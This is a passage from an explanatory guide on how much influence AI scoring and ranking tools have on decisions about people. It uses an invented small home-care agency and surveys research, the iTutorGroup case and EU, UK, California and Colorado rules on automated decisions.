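# Human oversight, testing and governance of AI tools that influence decisions about people, with a guide for small businesses

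## AI tools in decisions about people: the basic ideas

Many businesses use artificial intelligence (AI) tools when they choose whom to hire, which tenant to accept, whom to lend to or which worker to discipline. These tools are software that takes in applications, payment histories or time sheets and produces an output about each person, such as a score, rank, label, recommendation or summary. The business that uses the tool is the deployer. The company that builds or sells it is the supplier, though laws tend to call the supplier a "developer", "provider" or "vendor".

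A consequential decision is one that materially affects a person's access to work, housing, credit, insurance, education, health care or public services, or the terms on which they get them. Rejecting a rental applicant counts, as does asking an applicant for a bigger deposit than other tenants paid, but choosing which customers get a discount email doesn't.

Influence is how much the decision about a person would change if the tool's output about that person changed. If a letting agent would have picked the same tenant whatever the score, the score has no influence. Stakes are how much a wrong decision would harm the person, and how hard it would be to undo. Together, influence and stakes determine the level of safeguards, which is the amount of review, testing and supervision that a particular use of a tool gets. Different uses of the same tool may need different levels.

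### An invented home-care agency

Take an invented home-care agency with 25 staff. It receives 300 applications a year for 10 posts, and its manager uses three AI tools.

Tool A ranks the applicants, and the manager opens only the top 30. Tool B scores staff attendance and flags about 40 cases a year for a possible warning. Both came with software that the agency bought for more routine purposes, to collect applications and to run the rota. Tool C is a general chatbot, which the manager uses to draft interview invitations.

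So 270 applications a year, or nine in ten, go unread. Tool B's 40 flags average 1.6 per member of staff, though in a real firm a few people would probably account for most of them.

### How an output moves a decision

At the far end, the tool makes the decision and no person has to act for it to take effect, as when an online lender's system refuses everyone below a certain score. Any change in the tool's output therefore changes the decision.

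With screening out, the tool removes some people and a human chooses among those who remain. No human makes a decision about the people the tool removes, and the deployer usually learns nothing more about them. A false rejection occurs when the firm turns down a suitable person because of the tool's output. False rejections are hard to spot because a good carer who never got an interview, for example, has no chance to show the firm that they would have done the job well.

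A ranked list keeps every applicant, but those below the point where the reader stops are effectively rejected. The agency's manager stops at 30, so applicant number 31 is in the same position as someone a filter deleted. Tool A's supplier could still truthfully advertise it as software that leaves every decision to the employer. If the manager read all 300 applications, the software would have much less influence, though probably still some, because by number 280 she would be tired and would expect little from applicants ranked so low.

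A score can influence a decision through a cut-off, which makes it a form of screening, or by affecting the impression of whoever reads the file. Tool B's score determines which cases go to the manager. It therefore also affects people it doesn't flag, since a worker whose record is as patchy as a flagged colleague's may never have to explain it.

Recommending goes further, because the output points to a course of action. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, describes a British police example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2017 Durham Constabulary introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS relies on outside observers for this and gives no count of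 how often officers disagreed, so the case shows that a tool's influence can be strong but doesn't measure it. The EDPS attributes the risk to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. It advises deployers to treat a system as if it ran by itself when people rely heavily on its recommendations.

A summary can influence a decision even if it contains no verdict, because someone who reads only the summary can't weigh what it omits. Suppose a chatbot condenses a CV and drops the four years that the applicant spent nursing a parent. The manager rejects the applicant for lack of experience and believes the judgement was her own. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a useful test, which asks whether the person could have formed the same judgement by independent means or whether the judgement depends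 on the system's picture of the case. The manager could have opened the CV, but that possibility does little for the applicant if the manager never does so.

Drafting usually has the least influence, because the decision often comes first. The manager uses Tool C to write to people she has already chosen. The tool has more influence if the draft adds substance, for instance if she asks for "a letter about absences" and gets back a final warning. It also has more influence if she pastes in twenty CVs and asks for the best five. Tool C would then be ranking applicants, even though nobody had decided to adopt a hiring tool, bought one or signed a contract for one.

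### How the tools reach small firms

Like the agency, small firms mostly get these tools inside software they already pay for or through a general chatbot. Surveys measure both kinds of use poorly. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* counts paid AI services, and its analysts acknowledge that this leaves out free tools and AI features embedded in other applications. An owner may also answer "no" in good faith to a question about AI, unaware that a ranking feature is switched on in the recruitment inbox.

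The broadest American figures come from the Census Bureau. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 18% of firms use AI. Roughly 117,000 businesses responded, but the response rate was only around 10%. Among the adopters, 52% used AI in sales and marketing, the most common function. In 23% of firms, workers use AI in their tasks, mostly for writing and editing, and sometimes without the firm having formally adopted it.

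*AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* (Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reports a higher figure, with nearly 40% of small firms in a 2024 survey using AI or planning to. This overstates current use because it includes firms that were only planning to use AI, and neither source reports how many firms use AI in decisions about people.

For hiring, the best available survey is *The State of AI in HR 2026* by SHRM, an American association for human-resources (HR) professionals. In December 2025, 33% of respondents in organisations with 2 to 99 employees said their HR function used AI, compared with 60% in organisations with at least 5,000. Recruiting was the most common use at every size, and 27% of the whole sample used AI for it. SHRM gives no separate recruiting figure for small organisations, but that figure can't be higher than the 33%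 who use AI in HR at all.

Even that upper limit is uncertain, because the data are unweighted, the report gives its sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another, and every respondent was an HR professional. A 25-person firm where the owner does the hiring wouldn't appear. We can't tell from the survey whether such firms use less AI than the ones SHRM reached or rely more on free chatbots.

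It is even less clear how much these tools influence hiring. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a survey by Resume Genius, a company that sells CV-writing tools. In it, 32% of hiring managers said that AI ranks or recommends candidates while humans make the final decisions, 19% said that it screens some out under rules set by people, and 6% said that it can advance or reject candidates with limited human review. By contrast, WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), a notice from an accountants' body in Wisconsin, reports that 65% of hiring managers said that AI rejects applicants before any human sees them. The 6% and 65% figures can't both be accurate for the same practice. Question wording probably explains much of the gap, and neither figure deserves much weight.

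Better evidence comes from New Jersey, where Liu and colleagues, writing in the *Industrial and Labor Relations Review*, studied employers' use of AI at each stage of hiring and found it modest throughout. Use was highest for finding candidates, followed by decision support. Employers used AI more for non-managerial vacancies, such as care work, than for managerial ones.

None of these surveys has a usable small-business figure for letting or lending. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts AI use in finance and insurance at 33.9% of firms in May 2026. That figure covers any use of AI, including writing marketing copy, so it doesn't show how many lenders score borrowers with AI.

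### What testing, review and governance can each do

Testing means trying the tool on cases before it affects anybody. It is the only way to find a fault before somebody loses a job or a flat because of it. Firms usually test with a reference set, a fixed collection of cases with agreed right answers, which they keep so that they can repeat the test later.

Testing can also reveal patterns that don't show up in any single application. Suppose the agency runs Tool A on 300 old applications, 200 from women and 100 from men, and the top 30 contains 24 women and 6 men. The selection rate, which is the share of a group's applicants who pass a given step, is 12% for women and 6% for men. Somebody should look into that gap, although it doesn't prove that the tool is unfair. A manager reading applications one at a time would have no reason to investigate, because each of the 94 men left out might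 have a weak-looking CV.

In human review, a person examines an individual case and has the power to decide differently from the tool. This can reveal relevant facts that are missing from the data. For example, if Tool B flags a care worker for six absences that were all for jury service, a test of the tool could miss the problem because the tool scored the recorded absences correctly and the record didn't include the reason. A manager who asks her will quickly learn the reason and can override the tool, which means deciding against its output.

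However, reviewers can only catch mistakes in the cases they open. A manager who opens only Tool A's top 30 can catch its bad suggestions but will miss its false rejections, such as an excellent carer ranked at number 140.

Governance is the set of standing arrangements that determine who is responsible for a tool, what the firm records and rechecks, and when it stops using the tool. It deals with change over time. A supplier may update the ranking software in March with little notice, a new bus route may bring different applicants, or a manager who questioned Tool B's flags in January may be approving every one by June. A test from the previous autumn can't reveal these changes, and each decision may look reasonable at the time.

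*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, and systemic oversight, which works on results gathered over days or weeks. Its examples of systemic oversight include watching for drift in a model's performance and comparing how groups fare across many decisions. The paper adds a separate layer for legal and contractual duties, which in a small firm would fall under governance. The agency could rerun its reference set after each update and count overrides. It could also place a seeded case, one with a known wrong output, among real ones to see whether the reviewer notices the error.

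The EDPS warns against relying on human review alone, which tempts firms because a person is already there and testing costs money. It cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that suggested cancer treatments and in a number of cases recommended unsafe or incorrect ones. Its suppliers had counted on oncologists to catch the mistakes, but many lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it. If specialists struggled to do this, a care manager with a rota to fill shouldn't be the only check on a ranking tool.

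### Approving, monitoring and commanding

Human oversight covers all the ways people supervise a tool, from reviewing single cases to watching its overall results and switching it off. Writers usually sort these by the human's role. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, and a human "on the loop" monitors the tool and can step in. A human "in command" (some writers say "over the loop") decides what the tool is for, how to judge it and whether to keep it.

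*Humanwashing* (2026) argues that placing a human in, on or next to the loop does little to explain who controls what. Inconsistent use of the term "command" supports this argument. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* treats command as shaping how people use and evaluate a system over time. But Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, illustrate it with a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects a system's safety predictions in a clinical trial, which most people would call being in the loop.

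Baum and Laux offer a clearer test, which is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision follows, the person is a gate. If the decision goes ahead but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is a switch. An older scale of automation puts "the computer acts if the human approves" only one step away from "the human has a limited time to veto", but if a manager is off sick for a week, no warnings go out under the first arrangement and all of them go out under the second.

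The timing of a human check also matters. Someone who checks a batch of rejections before the emails go out can still reverse a mistaken one, but the same check a week later can only improve the treatment of future applicants.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the drawbacks of each type of human oversight. Approving every case gives the strongest control, but it is slow, and reviewers start rubber-stamping when the volume rises. Monitoring is more efficient but depends on people staying vigilant, which they don't do well for long. Human command of the overall system scales easily, but harm to an individual is discovered late. The paper proposes combining the three according to the stakes.

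At the agency, the manager is a gate for Tool B because no warning goes out unless she issues it, and for Tool C because she sends the invitations. Tool A is harder to classify. She is a gate for hiring, since nobody gets hired unless she acts, but 270 people drop out without her doing anything. Baum and Laux note that the label depends on where one draws the boundaries of the decision. Here, that choice also determines whether "a human makes every hiring decision" is honest or misleading.

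Baum and Laux also doubt that a gate amounts to oversight. They consider someone who clicks "approve" on every case without judging it to be part of the process, and reserve "human oversight" for a person prepared and able to correct the process from outside. That is narrower than ordinary usage, but it identifies a real difficulty for small firms, where the same person often approves the cases and oversees the process. They suggest two ways to ease it, which are having someone independent review the overall pattern, or designing the work so that disagreements between the reviewer and an independent benchmark become visible. Without either, only the agency's manager herself is in a position to notice that she has stopped reading Tool B's flags before she signs the warnings.

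## Why a tool's influence should set the level of safeguards

If the agency's manager signs every warning that Tool B suggests, her signatures don't show how much the tool contributed. She may have looked into each case and agreed, or signed without looking, and the paperwork would be the same. To tell the difference, one has to ask what she would have done if Tool B had produced a different output about the same worker.

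### Influence as a difference between two outcomes

A tool's influence on a person's case is the chance of an adverse decision if the output is unfavourable, minus the chance if it is favourable, with everything else held fixed. Suppose a care worker with a patchy attendance record would have a 70% chance of getting a warning if Tool B flagged her, and a 10% chance if it didn't. The tool's influence on her case is 60 percentage points. An influence of 0 means the output makes no difference to the decision, and 100 means the output determines it.

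In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) use the same idea to model a hiring manager. They consider what she would do with a single applicant if the tool recommended hiring, recommended rejection or made no recommendation. She ignores the tool for that applicant if her decision would be the same in all three cases, and complies if she would follow whichever recommendation she got. They exclude managers who would do the opposite of the advice, since that rarely makes sense. A tool's average influence is then the share of applicants for whom the manager complies, because reversing the recommendation reverses the decision only for those applicants.

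How often people agree with a tool can be a misleading measure of its influence, because they might have made the same decision without it. For example, a judge who would have released a defendant anyway still counts as following a recommendation to release. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges in one experiment followed the Public Safety Assessment, an American tool that scores defendants awaiting trial, 70% of the time. But Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the same tool and found that giving judges the assessment had little overall effect on their decisions.

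*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) discusses this trial and others before presenting its own experiment, which measured something close to the counterfactual. At a selective American university, admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications. The researchers couldn't ethically show officers scores they knew were worse, so they built two models of similar accuracy from slightly different historical data and randomly chose which model's score appeared. The models gave different scores to over 70% of applicants. Even when the two scores differed substantially, showing officers the more favourable one didn't meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission.

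The university used no cut-off, and officers reviewed the applicant's materials alongside the score. If the agency's Tool A produced scores of the same quality, it would have far more influence, because the manager never opens 270 of the 300 applications. A supplier therefore can't state a tool's influence in the brochure. The deployer has to estimate it for each use, for instance by having the manager decide some cases before she sees the tool's output.

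### A tool with total influence

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* summarises a case at the other extreme. iTutorGroup hired people to teach English to students in China. In May 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, sued the company, alleging that it had programmed its application software to automatically reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The EEOC alleged that more than 200 applicants lost the chance of work as a result.

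One of them received an immediate rejection. HR Dive reports that about a day later she applied again with identical information except for a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. Her second application was in effect a counterfactual test. By the EEOC's account, the tool's output was itself the decision, since a rejection took effect without anyone having to review the application.

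iTutorGroup denied all the allegations, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright notes, and the case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on them. Under a consent decree of 8 September 2023 the company paid $365,000, which works out at less than $1,830 for each person in the class. The decree also barred it from asking for a date of birth before making a job offer.

### From influence to expected harm

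Influence matters because it determines how many of a tool's mistakes reach people. A simple formula makes the connection:

**Expected harm = number of cases × share of outputs that are wrong × share of wrong outputs that carry through to the decision × loss per wrong decision**

To make errors easy to count, suppose Tool A labels the agency's applicants "suitable" or "unsuitable" instead of ranking them. It processes 300 applications a year and wrongly labels 24 applicants (8%) as unsuitable. If the manager rejects almost everyone with that label without reading their applications, 90% of these errors might lead to rejections, which is about 22 wrongful rejections a year. If she reads every application and treats the label as a hint, perhaps 20% would, which is about 5. These percentages are invented, but they show how the harm can differ even when the tool is equally accurate.

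The loss per wrong decision is an average. A few of those 22 people would have got a job after a fair reading. Most wouldn't have, because the agency has only 10 posts, but they still lost the chance of one.

Carry-through is a tool's influence measured only on its wrong outputs. If a manager follows good advice and spots bad advice, the tool has high influence but low carry-through, which is what deployers hope for. The evidence that people manage this is mixed. Lee and colleagues cite De-Arteaga and colleagues, who found that child-welfare hotline workers were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. They also cite Sele and Chugunova, who found that people monitoring a system were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. A firm has no good reason to assume that carry-through is lower than influence until it has checked its own reviewers.

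The formula also gives the value of a safeguard. Suppose testing leads the agency to change a setting and halve Tool A's errors, from 24 people to 12. This spares about 11 people a year with 90% carry-through, but only two or three with 20%. The same test at the same cost therefore spares four and a half times as many people where the tool has more influence.

The same reasoning applies to continuing supervision. If an update doubled Tool A's errors, the agency would wrong another 22 people a year at the higher level of carry-through and another 5 at the lower. The agency therefore has more reason to watch for such a change when the tool's influence is high. Human review reduces the carry-through. A reviewer who catches half of the errors that now get through would spare about 11 people a year at the higher level and two or three at the lower.

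### Why stakes multiply influence

The last term in the formula is the stakes, measured here in weeks of lost pay. The table shows the total loss from Tool A's 24 wrong labels at two levels each of carry-through and stakes.

| Carry-through | 1 week's pay lost per wrong decision | 20 weeks' pay lost per wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 weeks | 96 weeks |
| 90% | 22 weeks | 432 weeks |

Neither a tool's influence nor the stakes of the decision is enough on its own to set the level of safeguards. With a low-influence tool in a high-stakes decision, people lose 96 weeks of pay, more than four times the loss from a high-influence tool in a low-stakes one. But in the same high-stakes decision, raising the carry-through from 20% to 90% adds 336 weeks to the loss.

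*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a non-binding draft from the US Food and Drug Administration, also rates the risk of using an AI model by combining the model's influence with the consequence of a wrong decision. In one example, a model alone decides which participants in a drug trial can go home after taking a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. The risk is high because both factors are high.

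In another example, a model inspects images of vials to check that they contain the right volume. A wrong volume is serious too, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch, so the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium. These ratings seem a little too low, since a sample can miss a single badly filled vial. The agency's manager would face the same problem if she read 20 of the 270 applications that Tool A had buried. She would learn something about the tool, but it would still have just as much influence on the other 250 people.

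Kandikatla and Radeljić apply a similar grid to loans, education and patient scheduling, then match each rating to a form of human oversight. They rate scheduling low to medium because a missed appointment rarely causes serious harm. Such a grid is easy to use, but it hides how much cases differ. Theirs gives the same "medium" rating to high influence with low consequences and to low influence with high consequences, although the two differ by a factor of more than four in the table above.

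### Other ways to set the level

Safeguards should depend on a tool's influence as well as on what the person stands to lose. If they depended only on the stakes, Tool C, which drafts invitations after the manager has chosen whom to invite, would need the same testing as Tool A. The manager would also get no credit for reducing Tool A's influence by reading more applications. However, influence is harder to judge than stakes. Anyone can see that a home or a job matters, but influence is harder to measure and can change from week to week, and a firm that wants fewer checks has a motive to underestimate it. To guard against this, the agency can treat influence as high in any high-stakes use until somebody has measured it.

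Safeguards could depend on a tool's autonomy, meaning whether it acts without a person. This is usually easy to check, and the test would cover the kind of rule that the EEOC described at iTutorGroup. It would not cover Tool A, because a person makes every hiring decision. The EDPS notes that some writers use "quasi-automation" for this arrangement, in which a person makes the decision under the influence of a system's recommendation. The test would also cover software that hardly matters, such as a program that sends every applicant an acknowledgement.

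The level of safeguards should not depend on how advanced a tool's technology is, because that doesn't show how much a mistake would matter. The rule that the EEOC alleged only compares an age with a number, which a spreadsheet can do, so safeguards reserved for neural networks or chatbots would not have covered it. Basing safeguards on technology would let a supplier classify a product once for all its customers, and the errors of advanced tools may be harder to foresee and explain. The FDA draft mentions opacity and the risk that a model's performance will change when new data differ from its training data. Those two problems are good reasons to test such tools differently and to retest them more often.

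A few basics make sense for every tool, such as knowing that it is in use and who is responsible for it, but the remaining hours for checking should go where they prevent the most harm. Applying the same safeguards to every tool does have advantages. Nobody can misclassify a tool or game the categories, every applicant gets the same protection, and a busy owner can remember the rule. However, Kandikatla and Radeljić object to the burden of having a human approve every output, which in a small firm also takes time away from where it is needed. If the agency's manager divides 30 hours a year equally among her tools, she spends 10 hours checking invitations and only 10 checking a ranking that eliminates 270 people.

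### Is a human's final say enough?

Many suppliers and deployers would say that none of this is necessary as long as a person makes the final decision, and some good evidence supports them. The admissions officers were almost unaffected by which score they saw. Lee and colleagues also describe research by Cheng and colleagues on staff who screened child-welfare calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in the share of cases that went forward, and the workers' judgement narrowed it to 9%. *Man and machine* adds that some judges outperformed algorithmic recommendations, although that study covered only 62 judges.

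*Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) adds a theoretical argument. It analyses tools that can affect a decision only by making a recommendation, and concludes that they have limited power over a judge whose aims differ greatly from theirs. In the extreme case, the recommendation carries no information and the judge makes the same decision for everybody. A person who distrusts a tool's aims can therefore ignore its recommendations.

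However, the agency bought Tool A to find good carers, so the manager has no conflict of aims to put her on guard. The danger is that the tool will be wrong about someone, and she may not use her power to overrule it. The EDPS observes that people may hesitate to override a system for fear of the consequences if it later proves right. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models this reluctance by assuming that mistakes feel worse when they go against a recommendation, and finds that people in the model then follow the tool more.

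Discretion does not always correct a tool's faults either. Lee and colleagues cite Albright's research on a Kentucky bail reform that used risk scores to set recommended defaults. Judges overrode the defaults to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, which widened the racial gap in detention. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no real ability to do so.

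Whether a manager's final say is enough is therefore a factual question about each use of a tool. If the manager decides independently, the tool's influence will be low and the argument from expected harm will support lighter safeguards. The two positions conflict only when measured influence is high, and then the manager's authority to disagree has done little to protect the people affected.

### Influence can change

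If the manager stops questioning Tool B's flags because she is busy or has come to trust it, its influence might rise from 20% to 90%. Expected harm would then be four and a half times as high, but the safeguards would still be designed for 20% influence.

It is still unclear how common this is. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) assumes in its model that a judge becomes more responsive to a tool as she sees its recommendation in a larger share of her cases. In research on felony sentencing in Virginia, summarised by Lee and colleagues, Stevenson and Doleac found instead that judges used the risk scores less over time. McLaughlin and Spiess allow for changes in either direction, since a person's response may depend on the interface, how the firm explains the tool and experience with it.

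So the agency should repeat the measurement and plan for weeks when staff are stretched. If the manager checks Tool B's flags carefully in a quiet month but approves them all when two carers are off sick, the measurement from the second period is the safer basis for setting safeguards.

### Many firms may share the same tool

An influence of 20% may look tolerable to one agency because its manager would be responsible for wronging no more than a handful of people a year. Fifty agencies of the same size using the same tool in the same way would together wrong about 240 people a year.

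Sharing a tool also concentrates the harm on fewer people. Suppose a good carer applies to ten agencies that all use Tool A. If the tool wrongly labels her unsuitable, the same mistake affects all ten applications. Errors that occur together like this are called correlated. With 90% carry-through, and assuming the managers decide independently, she has about a 35% chance of losing out at all ten agencies because of the tool (0.9 to the power of ten). If the agencies used ten tools with unrelated errors, this would practically never happen. The average number of wrong decisions per applicant is the same either way, but with the shared tool they all fall on the same 8% of people.

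In the admissions experiment, two models were about equally accurate overall but gave most applicants different scores. This suggests that an applicant underrated by one model may do better under another. Applicants lose that second chance when every employer buys the same product.

This seriously limits what a single firm can work out from its own figures. The supplier knows how many customers it has, and a regulator could find out, so the supplier's testing should reflect the tool's combined influence across all of them. A small deployer can at least ask the supplier for the test results. But correlated errors make influence more important, if anything. If each of the ten agencies reduced its carry-through from 90% to 20%, the carer's chance of losing out at all ten because of the tool would fall from 35% to about one in ten million.

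### An accurate tool does good through its influence

Suppose the agency's manager would wrongly reject 12% of applicants, or 36 people, if she worked alone, and 24 people if she always followed Tool A. If she used her own judgement instead of the tool's in a randomly chosen half of cases, she would wrongly reject about 30, so reducing the tool's influence would make the outcome worse in this example.

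This is a realistic concern. McLaughlin and Spiess cite Hemmer and colleagues' review of 53 articles that compared people alone, algorithms alone and people with algorithmic help. People with algorithmic help did best in only 16 of the articles. McLaughlin and Spiess also cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks.

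The formula for expected harm needs correcting for this, because it includes only the harm that comes through the tool. When deciding whether to use a tool at all, the agency should compare that expected harm with the harm its manager would cause without the tool. It also shouldn't set a quota of overrides, because that would lead her to reject good advice to prove that she was paying attention.

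But a tool with strong safeguards can still have a lot of influence. Testing doesn't reduce a good tool's influence, and it is how the agency would learn that the tool makes fewer mistakes than the manager. Without a test, the 8% and 12% figures are guesses, and such figures are difficult to guess in hiring because false rejections are so hard to spot.

People and tools can also divide the work better. In an online experiment by McLaughlin and Spiess, participants made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from algorithms designed in different ways. Participants did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice selectively, when they are unsure. They outperformed both unassisted people and the best algorithm alone. The researchers knew every applicant's true ability, which no employer does, so the result shows that such a combination is possible, but not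 that a care agency would achieve it.

### Safeguards cost a small firm more per decision

Some safeguards take almost as much work at a small firm as at a large one. If it takes 20 hours to assemble a reference set and test Tool A, that is four minutes for each of the agency's 300 applications, but only 2.4 seconds each for a chain with 30,000. Requiring the same safeguards of both could discourage the small firm from using helpful tools, or lead it to keep using them without telling anyone.

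The formula partly supports this complaint. The agency has fewer cases than the chain, so a 20-hour test there prevents less harm in total. However, losing a job harms a carer as much at a 25-person employer as at a large one, and the expense of testing doesn't reduce that harm.

Setting safeguards by influence helps this small agency because it can spend almost nothing on Tool C and can lower Tool A's influence instead of paying for more elaborate checks. Reading the 270 applications that the manager now leaves unopened would take 13.5 hours a year at three minutes each. This takes less time than testing the tool, needs no specialist and means a person reads every application, though a tired reader may still defer to the ranking. If the agency has no time to read them all or test the tool, it can switch off the ranking and read a random sample, which at least gives a good carer at number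 140 the same chance as everyone else.

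## How much influence brings a tool under the law

The agency's manager can choose how closely to check her tools, but any law that applies sets a minimum. Most of these laws apply only once a tool has a certain amount of influence on a decision, and that threshold varies widely. The narrowest laws cover only tools that make the decision more or less by themselves, while the widest can cover a tool if a manager looked at its score before deciding.

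None of the laws sets its threshold as a number, so a firm that measures its tool's influence at 20 percentage points can't look up whether that is too much. The table lists the tests roughly from narrowest to widest. The EU's AI Act comes last because it starts from the type of decision and treats low influence only as a possible reason for an exemption.

| Law | Test | Start date | Size threshold or small-firm exemption | Main duty |
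|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR, Article 22) | Decision based "solely" on automated processing | 25 May 2018 | None | Make such decisions only on limited grounds, usually with a right to human intervention |
| UK data protection law (Articles 22A to 22D) | "No meaningful human involvement" | 5 February 2026 | None | Tell the person, and let them contest the decision before a human |
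| California privacy regulations | Tool "replaces or substantially replaces" human decision-making | 1 January 2027 | For-profit firms with revenue above about $26.6 million, or that trade heavily in personal data | Give notice, access and, with exceptions, a way to opt out |
| California SB 947 | Employer "primarily relies" on the output | Check the bill's status with the legislature | Check the bill's final text | Corroborate the output |
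| Colorado SB 26-189 | Output "materially influences" the decision | 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold | No minimum size in the definition of deployer; health-privacy exemption | Give notice, explain adverse decisions, allow correction and review |
| California civil rights regulations | Tool makes or "facilitates" a decision about a job | 1 October 2025 | Employers with fewer than five staff are generally exempt | Avoid discrimination and keep records for four years |
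| EU AI Act | Use appears on a high-risk list and no exemption applies | 2 December 2027 | None for deployers | Supervise and monitor the tool |

### Decisions that a tool makes alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A business may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The examples in the regulation's preamble are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention.

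If "solely" is read literally, a firm could avoid Article 22 by paying somebody to click "approve" on every case. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidance they endorsed in 2018. Under this guidance, businesses can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice widened the test in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit-reference company, had given a bank a score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and the bank made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to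 enter into, carry out or end a contract.

The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If the court had found that only the bank made a decision, the applicant couldn't have used Article 22 against SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score. The bank would have had to answer for a score that it probably couldn't explain.

So a decision can count as solely automated even when a human at another company has the final say. But the court didn't define "strongly". In the banks' case, the score's influence was close to total, so the ruling is hard to apply to a score that changes the chance of refusal by 30 or 40 percentage points. A small lender that buys scores should at least find out how often it departs from them.

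The UK changed its version of the test through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, a decision there is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The UK now allows most solely automated decisions without consent or a contract, as long as the business provides safeguards.

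UK law sets stricter limits on automated decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. A British agency that let Tool B issue attendance warnings by itself would need a much stronger legal basis if the tool used data on why staff were off sick than if it only counted late arrivals.

### California's test of human involvement

California's privacy regulations apply to technology that "replaces or substantially replaces" human decision-making. A tool does this if the business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person has to:

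- know how to interpret the tool's output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision; and
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A letting manager who can accept or refuse any applicant but looks only at the score fails the second condition, so the tool has substantially replaced her. If she also reads and considers the references and payslips, the regulations do not cover her use of the tool.

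These conditions describe what the person does, not how much the tool changed the result. The letting manager could read every document, trust the score more than her own judgement and follow it every time. The score's influence would be high, but she would have a good argument that the regulations don't apply. The conditions are still useful because a firm can check them without running an experiment.

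Covered businesses have three main duties, according to the National Law Review's *Deadline Approaches for Complying With California Rules on Automated Decision-making Technology*. They must give notice before using the tool, let people opt out, and explain on request how the tool processed their information. An employer doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. It also doesn't have to offer one if it uses the tool only to assess a person's ability to do a job when hiring, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

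Most small firms will never reach the test of human involvement, because California's regulations cover only for-profit businesses that meet at least one of three criteria. The business must have annual revenue above $26.625 million (a threshold the state is due to adjust in January 2027), buy, sell or share the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn at least half of its revenue from selling or sharing such data. A 25-person home-care agency would almost certainly be too small to be covered. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) also notes in *A view from DC* that many automated systems may fall outside California's rules because of the scope of the underlying privacy law.

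Its applicants still have protection. California's separate civil rights regulations cover automated systems that make or "facilitate" decisions about jobs, which would easily include Tool A's ranking. They generally apply to employers with at least five staff. Older discrimination laws also apply, however much or little the tool influences the decision. The EEOC sued iTutorGroup under one of them, a 1967 age-discrimination law that covers private employers with at least 20 employees.

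### Decisions that rely mainly on a tool

California's SB 947 concerns employers who "primarily rely" on a tool's output. This phrase can cover a decision in which a human took a real part, as long as the output was the main basis. The bill requires these employers to corroborate the output, so they need support for the decision from outside the tool.

Suppose Tool B flags a carer for six absences, and the manager opens the attendance record, counts six absences and issues a warning. The manager has looked at something besides the flag, which might be enough human involvement under the privacy regulations. But the record contains the same data that produced the flag, so she has still relied mainly on Tool B. To corroborate the flag, she would need new information, such as the carer's explanation for the absences.

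SB 947 follows an earlier bill on automated workplace decisions, SB 7, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025. An employer should confirm the newer bill's status and final wording with the legislature before planning around it. Corroborating a tool's flags is sensible whether or not the bill becomes law, and a firm with 40 flags a year can do it mostly by having a conversation about each one.

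### Colorado's lower threshold

Colorado's test covers many decisions that a human makes after real thought. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a business has duties if it uses a tool to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The tool's output must be a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than trivial. It must also affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people or by limiting the options. The Act excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses.

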